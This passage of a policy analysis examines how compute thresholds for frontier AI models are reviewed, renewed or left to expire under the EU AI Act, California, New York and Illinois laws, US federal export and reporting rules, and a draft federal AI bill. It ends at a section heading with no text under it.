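The regulator would also have to guard the old reports. In January 2024, six months after the chemical rules expired, hackers broke into the CISA system that held companies' filings. They may have reached security plans, assessments of weak points and the personal details of people companies had submitted for vetting, according to Bulk Transporter's *Hackers target CISA’s chemical security portal*. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything. AI developers' reports could be just as sensitive, so a law that lets the reporting duty expire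 would still need to fund their protection.

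## Review clauses for compute thresholds in Europe and the American states

Developers would have to keep filing reports under a law with a review clause, because a review can't end that duty. The European Union and California both rely on reviews to keep their compute thresholds up to date. By mid-2025 two large EU governments and several experts wanted the EU to revise its threshold, but a year later it was still 10^25 FLOP. California's first review is due on January 1, 2027.

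### How the EU can change its threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which are roughly capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the law can still cover a dangerous small model even if the threshold is high.

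The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out two weeks before these duties began to apply in August 2025. They confirm that a provider can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), but each provider has to make its own case. Guidelines can't amend the law, so the threshold did not change.

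Only a delegated act can change the compute threshold without new legislation. The European Commission makes delegated acts under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The article sets no date for amendments and doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

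The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a legal duty to update the threshold. But the duty is hard to enforce because the Commission is the first to judge whether an update is necessary. It would be easier to enforce if it had a deadline, because a government could then sue the Commission for missing it. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a December 2013 deadline to define which chemicals disrupt hormones. Even after the ruling, the Commission didn't adopt the definition until 2017.

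The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim of updating the threshold is to keep singling out the most advanced models. It notes that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. If updates serve that aim, the threshold should generally rise as the leading companies train larger models.

Before adopting a new threshold, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Parliament can block the change only with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so being absent has the same effect as voting against an objection.

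If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on January 11, 2027, it could take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July if the Parliament asked for more time. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest training runs would double in size in the six months to mid-July. Heim and Koessler want checks every couple of months to lead to immediate changes. The procedure is too slow for that, though it is much faster than passing a new EU law.

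### A power that renews itself

The threshold has no expiry date, but the Commission's power to change it lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, under the European Commission's *Article 97*. The power then renews for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the power by about November 1, 2028, and the Parliament and the Council have until about May 1, 2029 to object.

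Opponents of the Commission's power to change the threshold therefore have to find the votes to end it. Ending it wouldn't free any company from its duties, because the threshold would stay at its current level and raising it would take a new law. A government that wanted fewer companies covered would gain nothing by ending the power, though one that feared the Commission might lower the threshold would have a better reason to object. Either the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, with the same result, but changes the Commission had already made would remain in force.

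The Act's main review clauses are in *Article 112*. The European Commission must check the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI every year. By August 2, 2028, it must report on how well the supervision system works and whether the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has enough powers. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that.

None of these reviews has to cover the compute threshold specifically, though the 2029 evaluation could. That evaluation is due about three months after the deadline for the Parliament and the Council to object to renewing the Commission's power. Unless it comes early, they will have to rely on the Commission's separate report when they decide.

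Five years is also a long time for a compute threshold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training runs in August 2029 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as those in August 2024. A review after five years might show that the threshold had been wrong for years, but it couldn't keep the threshold current. In practice, the EU depends on the Commission to update it under Article 51.

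The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but didn't change the 10^25 compute threshold or the review dates in Article 112. It gave the Commission some new delegated powers and kept the existing dates for the Commission's power to change the threshold.

### A year of requests for a new threshold

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief governments in September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

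In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of the threshold by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study, which does not represent the Commission's position, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risk.

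Erben and colleagues first distinguish two purposes a compute threshold might serve. A regulator may want to study the most advanced models to learn what is coming next, which requires a threshold that rises over time. Or it may want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, which may require lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues favor the first purpose and suggest that the threshold identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

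They give two other reasons for a higher threshold. The regulator has limited staff, and each model may take a lot of work to assess. Society can also adapt to an ability that was once dangerous, for example by using other AI models for defense. In their view, as abilities spread to smaller models, the regulator should use other tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower threshold could cover many old models.

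Coverage is hard to predict. The study's estimates of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, made for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator with staff for 20 assessments would be slightly overstretched at the lowest estimate and overwhelmed at the highest. But providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission should soon be able to count the models instead of estimating them.

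Erben and colleagues want a review twice a year. Each review would have to set a threshold that allows for the largest training runs doubling over the next six months. Developers would also need warning, because a training run typically takes two to six months and a company could otherwise be surprised by a rule change partway through. The researchers suggest publishing a non-binding range of likely future thresholds.

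Frequent reviews also have drawbacks. Companies can time their training runs around them, and the leading laboratories can choose what to reveal to influence the next threshold. A large developer that wanted the rules to cover its rivals might keep quiet about its biggest run, so that the regulator underestimated how much compute frontier models use and set the threshold too low.

Even the proposed 10^26 would soon have become outdated. If EU legislators had made the threshold grow fourfold a year from December 2023, when they agreed on the Act, it would have reached 10^26 around August 2025 and about 6.4 × 10^26 by December 2026.

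The European Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes an MLex report on an internal note. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The official text of July 27, 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose AI providers.

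In late July 2026, about a year after MLex reported the French and German requests, the Commission still had not changed the threshold. It had the power to do so without a vote or court approval, a study recommending a specific number, and support from two of the largest member states. This is a problem for people who expect a regulator to keep a threshold up to date.

The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Changing the threshold just before enforcement began would have made the law less predictable for companies that had prepared for it, and whether to raise or lower it depends on a policy choice that the study left to the regulator. But because the law set no deadline for a decision, the Commission never had to explain the delay.

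### The EU's first yearly review

The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for the yearly review of banned and high-risk uses, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The finished report reached the Council on May 20, 2026, about nine months late.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on consultations with member states and the public and a review of 3,791 reported AI incidents. Nearly half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 percent were relevant enough for a closer look. The report identified one potential gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

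The Parliament and the Council had already agreed to fill that gap on May 7, thirteen days before the report arrived, when they settled the terms of the Digital Omnibus, which included bans on both kinds of system. The published report came too late to prompt the change, but the review may still have helped. The Commission had told a member of the Parliament in a letter, reported in March, that the existing bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes.

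EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the new bans through the wrong process when Article 112 already provided the right one. But Article 112 leads only to a report and perhaps a proposal, so the Parliament and the Council would still have had to pass a law, and victims would have waited longer for it.

On everything else, the report mostly concluded that it was too early to judge. The bans had applied only since February 2025, and the rules for enforcing them wouldn't apply until August 2026. Most member states in the main consultation saw no need for changes. A yearly review can evidently take place before there is any evidence to review. That would matter less for a compute threshold, because a regulator can count the models above it without waiting to see whether the duties work.

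The Commission had also stopped collecting incidents for the review at the end of May 2025, almost a year before it sent the report. If a review of the compute threshold had the same delay, the largest training runs would grow about fourfold between the end of data collection and the recommendation.

One late review doesn't establish how often reviews are late, but the other European evidence is also discouraging. The European Court of Auditors found that the Parliament and the Council seldom responded directly to the Commission's reviews, so even a punctual review may change little. The American survey of agencies found that clear intervals make reviews more likely, but the Commission missed the yearly interval in Article 112 even though it was clear.

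The omnibus shows that a different kind of deadline can make EU legislators act. The Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If legislators had done nothing, the duties would have started without most of the standards. The omnibus postponed the duties and entered into force on July 27, six days before they would have begun.

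Legislators met a deadline that would have changed companies' obligations, while the Commission missed one that only required a report. The comparison is imperfect because industry and the German government pushed hard for the omnibus, and the review of banned uses had no similar lobby. But France and Germany also wanted a new compute threshold, and they didn't get it by July.

The omnibus also came to include other changes, much as renewal bills do in Congress. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, extended some privileges of small companies to medium-sized ones, and gave the AI Office powers to inspect the premises of some AI companies and impose daily penalties. EDRi complains that putting a law into effect has become a second chance to rewrite it. Its paper supports part of the case against sunset clauses, since a date on which obligations change can lead to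 a bill to which legislators add other provisions.

### What the American states ask for

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset the bill's compute thresholds by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new board. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original 10^26 FLOP threshold would have continued to apply until the agency acted.

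Because the bill exempted models costing $100 million or less, the minimum amount of compute for a model to be covered would have risen as computation got cheaper, even if the agency had never changed the compute threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, a model needs about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. If the cost of computation halved in 2.1 years, that minimum would roughly double to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

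SB 53, California's 2025 law, gives officials less power. The Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules and consult industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also favor definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Compute fits both criteria well, so the department may be more likely to recommend a new compute threshold than a different kind of measure.

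The department can't change the threshold itself. It sends its report to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change it, and SB 53 doesn't require a vote. If legislators ignore the report, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the department writes another report the next year.

An outdated compute threshold might matter less in California than in the EU because SB 53 also has a $500 million revenue test. A start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP with less revenue than that faces only the lighter duties. But the revenue test can become outdated too. If AI companies' revenues grow quickly, more of them will exceed both thresholds, and the Legislature would have to change both.

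New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The amended law lets state regulators write rules, so they can fill in details that California left to its Legislature. A rule about the contents of a safety report changes what the law requires but may not change which companies it covers, so a review that only counted the companies above the threshold would miss it. New York legislators who wanted to keep the law narrow would need to track the regulators' new rules as well as the number of companies covered.

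Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits check whether developers are meeting their duties, but they don't review the law itself, so a developer can pass every audit even if the law covers far too many companies. The audits could still produce useful evidence for a review of the law, such as how much the duties cost companies of different sizes.

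The table compares the European provisions with the two Californian ones.

| Provision | What is under review | Who reviews it, and when | Who can change the number | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Whether 10^25 FLOP still reflects the state of the art | The Commission, "when necessary" | The Commission, up or down, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 10^25 stays |
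| EU AI Act, Article 97 | The Commission's power to change the number | The Commission reports by about Nov. 1, 2028; objections by about May 1, 2029 | The Commission, for as long as it keeps the power | The power renews for five years |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The whole Act | The Commission, by Aug. 2, 2029 and every four years | The Parliament and the Council, up or down, by passing a law | 10^25 stays |
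| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The compute thresholds | A state agency, by Jan. 1, 2027 and every year | The agency, up or down, with a board's approval | 10^26 stays |
| California SB 53 | The definitions of frontier models and developers | The Department of Technology, by Jan. 1, 2027 and every year | The Legislature, up or down, by passing a law | 10^26 stays |

The laws differ considerably in who can change the compute threshold, but the threshold never rises unless someone acts, even as cheaper computing brings more companies over it.

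### Leverage and pressure

A rule with a review clause doesn't expire automatically, so security agencies and companies have less bargaining power than they would under a sunset clause. An agency that wants the power to test models before release can't attach it to a renewal bill that legislators are afraid to reject. Legislators can refuse the new power and keep the existing reporting requirements. Companies likewise can't hold up a renewal until they get a higher threshold.

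Without that threat, legislators may find it easier to vote for what they want. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 legislators wanted to keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, 35 wanted to raise it to 10^27, and 25 wanted no rule. The 35 voted for a clean extension because they feared a lapse. With a review clause, they can vote for 10^27, and the 25 will probably join them because the higher threshold covers fewer companies. The 10^27 threshold would then win 60 to 40.

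But a review clause doesn't guarantee that vote. If one of the forty chairs the committee, the chair can receive the reviewers' report and never schedule a bill. Under a sunset clause that would end the rule, but under a review clause the rule stays as it is, which is what the forty want. A review clause removes the threat of expiry that distorted the vote, but it also removes the pressure to hold one.

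The Commission is in a similar position to that chair. Only it can start a change to the threshold by delegated act, and it also proposes nearly all EU legislation. France and Germany can ask for a higher number, but they can't put a delegated act to a vote themselves. Their strongest formal threat would be to persuade the Council to revoke the Commission's power, which would leave the threshold at the level they want to raise.

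A legislature could restore some of the pressure by guaranteeing a vote on the reviewers' recommendation. For example, California's Legislature could require itself to vote on any new threshold the Department of Technology recommended within 60 days of receiving the department's report. If the vote failed, the old threshold would continue, so neither side could use a lapse to demand something else. Legislators who wanted to keep the lower threshold would have to defend it in public. The department would gain influence, though, because it would choose the threshold that came to a vote. It could also still prevent a vote by recommending no change.

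## How federal rules on compute and cloud services have ended or grown

California's legislators would have to pass a bill to change the state's compute threshold. Federal compute rules have begun and ended without a vote in Congress, because presidents and the Commerce Department made them under older laws. Only some of those laws expire, so the history of the rules shows whether an expiry date in the underlying law affected them.

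### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 320,000 A100 chips. Biden told the Commerce Department to keep these thresholds up to date, which gave it the power to change them.

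In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, so Trump didn't have to show that the reports were useless or count the companies filing them. But the revocation didn't change the law the order relied on, so a later president could require the same reports without asking Congress.

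That law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Biden used a section that lets the government demand information from companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the Act that never expire, and the one Biden used isn't among them. When Biden signed the order, that section was due to expire on September 30, 2025, but Trump ended the reports eight months before then.

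### Seventy-five years of renewals

The 1950 Act gave the president seven sets of powers. In 1953 Congress renewed three and let four expire, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The four that expired had let the president requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Few expiry dates have ended such strong powers, but the Korean War was nearly over and Congress might have repealed these powers anyway.

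Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, or about once every 17 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* says that some renewals changed little except the date, while others amended the powers. In renewal bills and other laws, Congress also broadened the definition of national defense, so presidents could use the Act for more purposes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the result "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". One of the newer uses, collecting safety-test results from AI developers, didn't need congressional approval.

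The Defense Production Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November with a new expiration date of January 30, 2026. The annual defense bill then moved that date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that during the lapse, agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts, which suppliers must fill ahead of other customers' orders. Agencies could arguably keep placing orders under existing rated contracts. If Biden's order had still been in force, Commerce would have lacked the power to compel reports for about six weeks, and one of the proposed quarterly reports would probably have been due in that time.

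Members of Congress made two proposals to extend the Act past its 2026 deadline. A House bill would have extended it for five years and changed some of its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed extending it to 2031 without other changes.

On October 8, eight days after the deadline, Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million under the Act on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This suggests that Congress had renewed the Act, perhaps in the September stopgap bill that extended the cyber information-sharing law. The announcement doesn't prove renewal, because agencies can carry out some existing commitments after a lapse.

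A vote on the whole Act would have shown little about whether members wanted the AI reports. They would also have been deciding whether the president could speed up weapons production and support mining, and few would have rejected those powers over a compute threshold. If Congress wants to vote on a compute rule separately, the rule needs its own expiry date.

### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

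The January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers rested on two executive orders. Trump's order of January 19, 2021, called for the identity checks, and Biden's 2023 order added the reports on customers who train large AI models. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the reports lost their legal basis, but the 2021 order remained in effect. The Commerce Department had not finalized either part of the proposal.

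The 2021 order relied on a national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Formally, this is a sunset clause with a one-year term. But the president both uses the powers and decides whether to renew them, so keeping them doesn't require a vote in Congress. Obama, Trump and Biden all renewed the 2015 emergency. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto the resolution.

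Presidents have also used emergency powers to keep export controls in force after the law behind them expired. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licenses for exports with possible military uses. Congress let it lapse several times. When it was about to lapse again in August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency and ordered the export rules to stay in force. Bush and later presidents renewed that emergency every year for seventeen years, so exporters still needed licenses.

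A legislator who blocked the Act's renewal to win looser controls would have gained very little. Two senators suggested a similar substitute for Section 702 in June 2026.

In 2018 Congress replaced the old Act with the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date and passed as part of the annual defense bill. According to Cremean (2026), the new Act expanded the government's jurisdiction over emerging technologies, with economic considerations as a restraint. Commerce imposed its 2025 and 2026 export controls on AI chips and models under this Act.

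### The diffusion rule's long ending

Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. Exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and developers of closed models keep them private. Commerce exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with public weights, so this control would have narrowed as public models improved.

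A cloud company could break the rule by helping a customer export a model without a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) says cloud companies should therefore ask whether customers intend to export the models they train. Companies had 120 days, until mid-May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

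Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the rule's formal rescission to November 2026, though some accounts treat that announcement as the end of the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for the eighteen months in between, and companies weren't sure which parts of it mattered. On May 31, 2026, Commerce had to clarify that a separate 2023 requirement still applied to chips sold to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

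The rescission was also incomplete. Commerce removed the control on model weights, along with its 10^26 trigger, but kept the worldwide scope of a rule that covers foreign-made chips produced with American technology. An expiry date would have given companies a definite end date to plan for. Non-enforcement instead let Commerce choose, eighteen months later, which of its new powers to keep.

### Two models withdrawn by letter

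On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new frontier models. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of those models, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the order that led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

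Commerce required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. In the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought the technique found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

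Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep exports from reaching the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, though Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country.

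It is doubtful that those powers cover the use of a model. Since 2009 Commerce had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the user received no code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so the company hasn't released the technology to them. Commerce could reply that competitors can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the export rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

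An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. On June 26, Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order had no compute threshold because Commerce named the models it covered, two products from one company. The order was short and narrow, but its effect was far more severe than that of anything in Biden's reporting rules. Because Anthropic had also given the government a preview of the model before releasing it, HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary such reviews are.

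Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could next publish technical criteria for controlled models in a temporary category of its export list. Controls in that category end after a year unless Commerce extends them or moves the item to a permanent category. As with national emergencies, the officials who want the power can renew it themselves. In January 2020 Commerce used the category for AI software that analyzes satellite images, and it extended that control a year later.

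### Chips used from a distance

Customer checks came back in 2026 as a condition for selling chips. In January the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began requiring buyers of certain chips in China to screen the people who use those chips remotely. License applicants must also list remote users connected to eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The same rule made the sales easier to approve. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that Commerce moved from presuming it would refuse a license to judging each application on its merits. Commerce made both changes without a renewal bill to bargain over.

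In November, Commerce went further with a new rule that requires a license for advanced chips going into any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The trigger is 12 million units of total processing performance. To score a chip, Commerce multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000, so about 2,400 of these chips would reach the trigger. Biden's reporting threshold for clusters was about 130 times higher. His order required only a report, but it applied regardless of who the customers were, while the new trigger affects only data centers that sell to companies in the listed places.

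Morrison Foerster describes several features that extend the rule's reach:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule applies if someone starts serving these customers years after buying the chips.
- Data centers that already serve them above the trigger have 90 days to get a license.
- Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

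Coverage could keep growing without another rule. If new chips score twice as high as an A100, 1,200 of them will reach the trigger. Commerce called this an interim final rule, which means that it takes effect while the agency collects public comments and stays in force until the agency changes it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access directly, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that Commerce needed new authority to regulate remote access. In November, Commerce partly avoided that problem by controlling the chips according to how the buyer uses them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says this "materially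 narrows" the old position that cloud access isn't an export, but doesn't entirely overturn it.

The government says it wanted the rule to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around limits on chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. No expiring law prompted the rule.

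Congress could still add to these controls. Supporters of broader controls can use the annual must-pass defense bill, whether or not an export law is about to expire.

### Who ended the rules and who widened them

| Federal action | Legal basis | Does the basis expire? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and clusters, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Yes, unless Congress renews it | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
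| Cloud customer checks, proposed 2024 | Emergency powers | Yes, each year unless the president renews it | Not final when Trump took office; part of the basis revoked |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Export Control Reform Act | No | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | No | Commerce lifted it after eighteen days |
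| Remote access to chips, November 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | No | In force |

The executive branch chose to end the reporting order, the diffusion rule and the order to Anthropic. The largest expansions, in June and November 2026, came from new uses of a permanent law. This fits the Australian evidence that governments widen their powers when something alarms them, whether or not a deadline is near. It is also evidence against the view that renewal bills cause most of the growth in government powers.

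This record is weaker evidence about what expiry dates would do for compute rules. Congress never enacted any of these thresholds, so none of them came up for a vote of its own. A change of president ended Biden's reporting requirement much as a sunset clause might have, but without the review that supporters of sunsets want. Trump removed the requirement for all developers, although raising the threshold would have exempted the smaller ones while keeping it for the largest.

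The export law is permanent, so it would remain in force after a compute law expired. Suppose a three-year law requires developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, and Congress lets it lapse because it has come to cover too many companies. The reports would stop, but Commerce could still send a developer a letter like Anthropic's, and courts might uphold it. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the export power too, for example by ending any order against a named model after 60 days unless Commerce publishes a general rule that companies can comment on and challenge.

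## Expiry dates written into AI bills and laws

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* eight days before Commerce sent its order to Anthropic. The draft would put duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Both parts would expire three years after enactment. In July, Obernolte introduced a bill with many of the same duties but no expiry date.

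### What would end after three years

The draft counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its duties would apply to companies that had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. When they release a new frontier model, they would have to publish a report on its intended uses and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers would also have 15 days to tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

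Within a year of enactment, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and start following it. Twice a year, licensed auditors would check whether the company had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for three years.

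The override of state law covers far more models than the federal duties do. States couldn't enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", whatever the model's size. For example, a state couldn't require safety tests for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, even though the federal duties wouldn't apply to that model. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use a model after its release.

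DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could override the three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office said the clause would also override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft has separate expiry clauses for the developers' reporting duties, the audits, the center's legal basis and the override. The whistleblower section has no expiry date, but it protects people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be fewer federal rules to violate after a lapse.

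The draft combines these deadlines with a yearly review. The center's director would have to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and only Congress could make them. If the law took effect on January 1, 2027, the first risk plans and audits would be due by January 1, 2028, the same day as the director's first report. The second report would come a year later, and the third would be due on January 1, 2030, the day the law expired. Unless the director finished the third report early, Congress would have only one report based on actual audits before it had to vote.

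The audit section would require developers and auditors to keep audit reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but the section itself would expire after three. If Congress let it lapse, a developer could apparently delete the evidence a later Congress would need to decide whether to bring the audits back. Moving the record-keeping duty to a section without an expiry date could fix this.

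### Why it matters that both parts expire

The effect of a lapse depends on which parts of the law expire.

| What expires | Federal duties after a lapse | State development laws after a lapse | Who gains by blocking renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the federal duties | End | Still blocked | Developers who want no rules |
| Only the override of state laws | Continue | Return | States and people who want stricter rules |
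| Both | End | Return | It depends on how strict the state laws are |

Under the June draft, both the federal duties and the override of state laws would expire, which would give each side a reason to negotiate. Developers would lose a single national set of rules, and safety groups would lose the federal audits. If only the duties expired, developers could oppose renewing them and still keep their protection from state laws. If only the override expired, people who wanted stricter rules could wait for the states to regain their powers while the federal duties continued.

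State laws would also make it harder to use the deadline to demand something extreme. In the agenda-setter example, the median legislator wants a rule at 1 on the scale and will accept anything up to 2 if the alternative is no rule. If the revived state laws are equivalent to a rule at 0.6, the median legislator will accept only bills between 0.6 and 1.4. A drafter who wants the power to block releases, at 3, can then get at most 1.4 instead of 2. A drafter who wants a weak rule at 0.5 can't get below 0.6.

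This also weakens the threat to block renewal, which supporters of sunsets rely on to narrow a rule. The twenty-five newly covered companies in the earlier example couldn't escape regulation by blocking renewal, because that would bring back California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold. Those with less than $500 million in revenue would face only California's lighter duties, but they might also have to follow other states' rules.

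States would legally regain their power as soon as the federal law expired, because a federal override normally leaves state laws on the books. But officials in California would have to restart a program they hadn't run for three years. States might also have new laws ready by then, so neither side could be sure how strict the alternative would be. A company might let the federal law lapse if it expected the states to be lenient, but it would push hard for renewal if it expected fifty different testing rules.

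### Objections to the June draft

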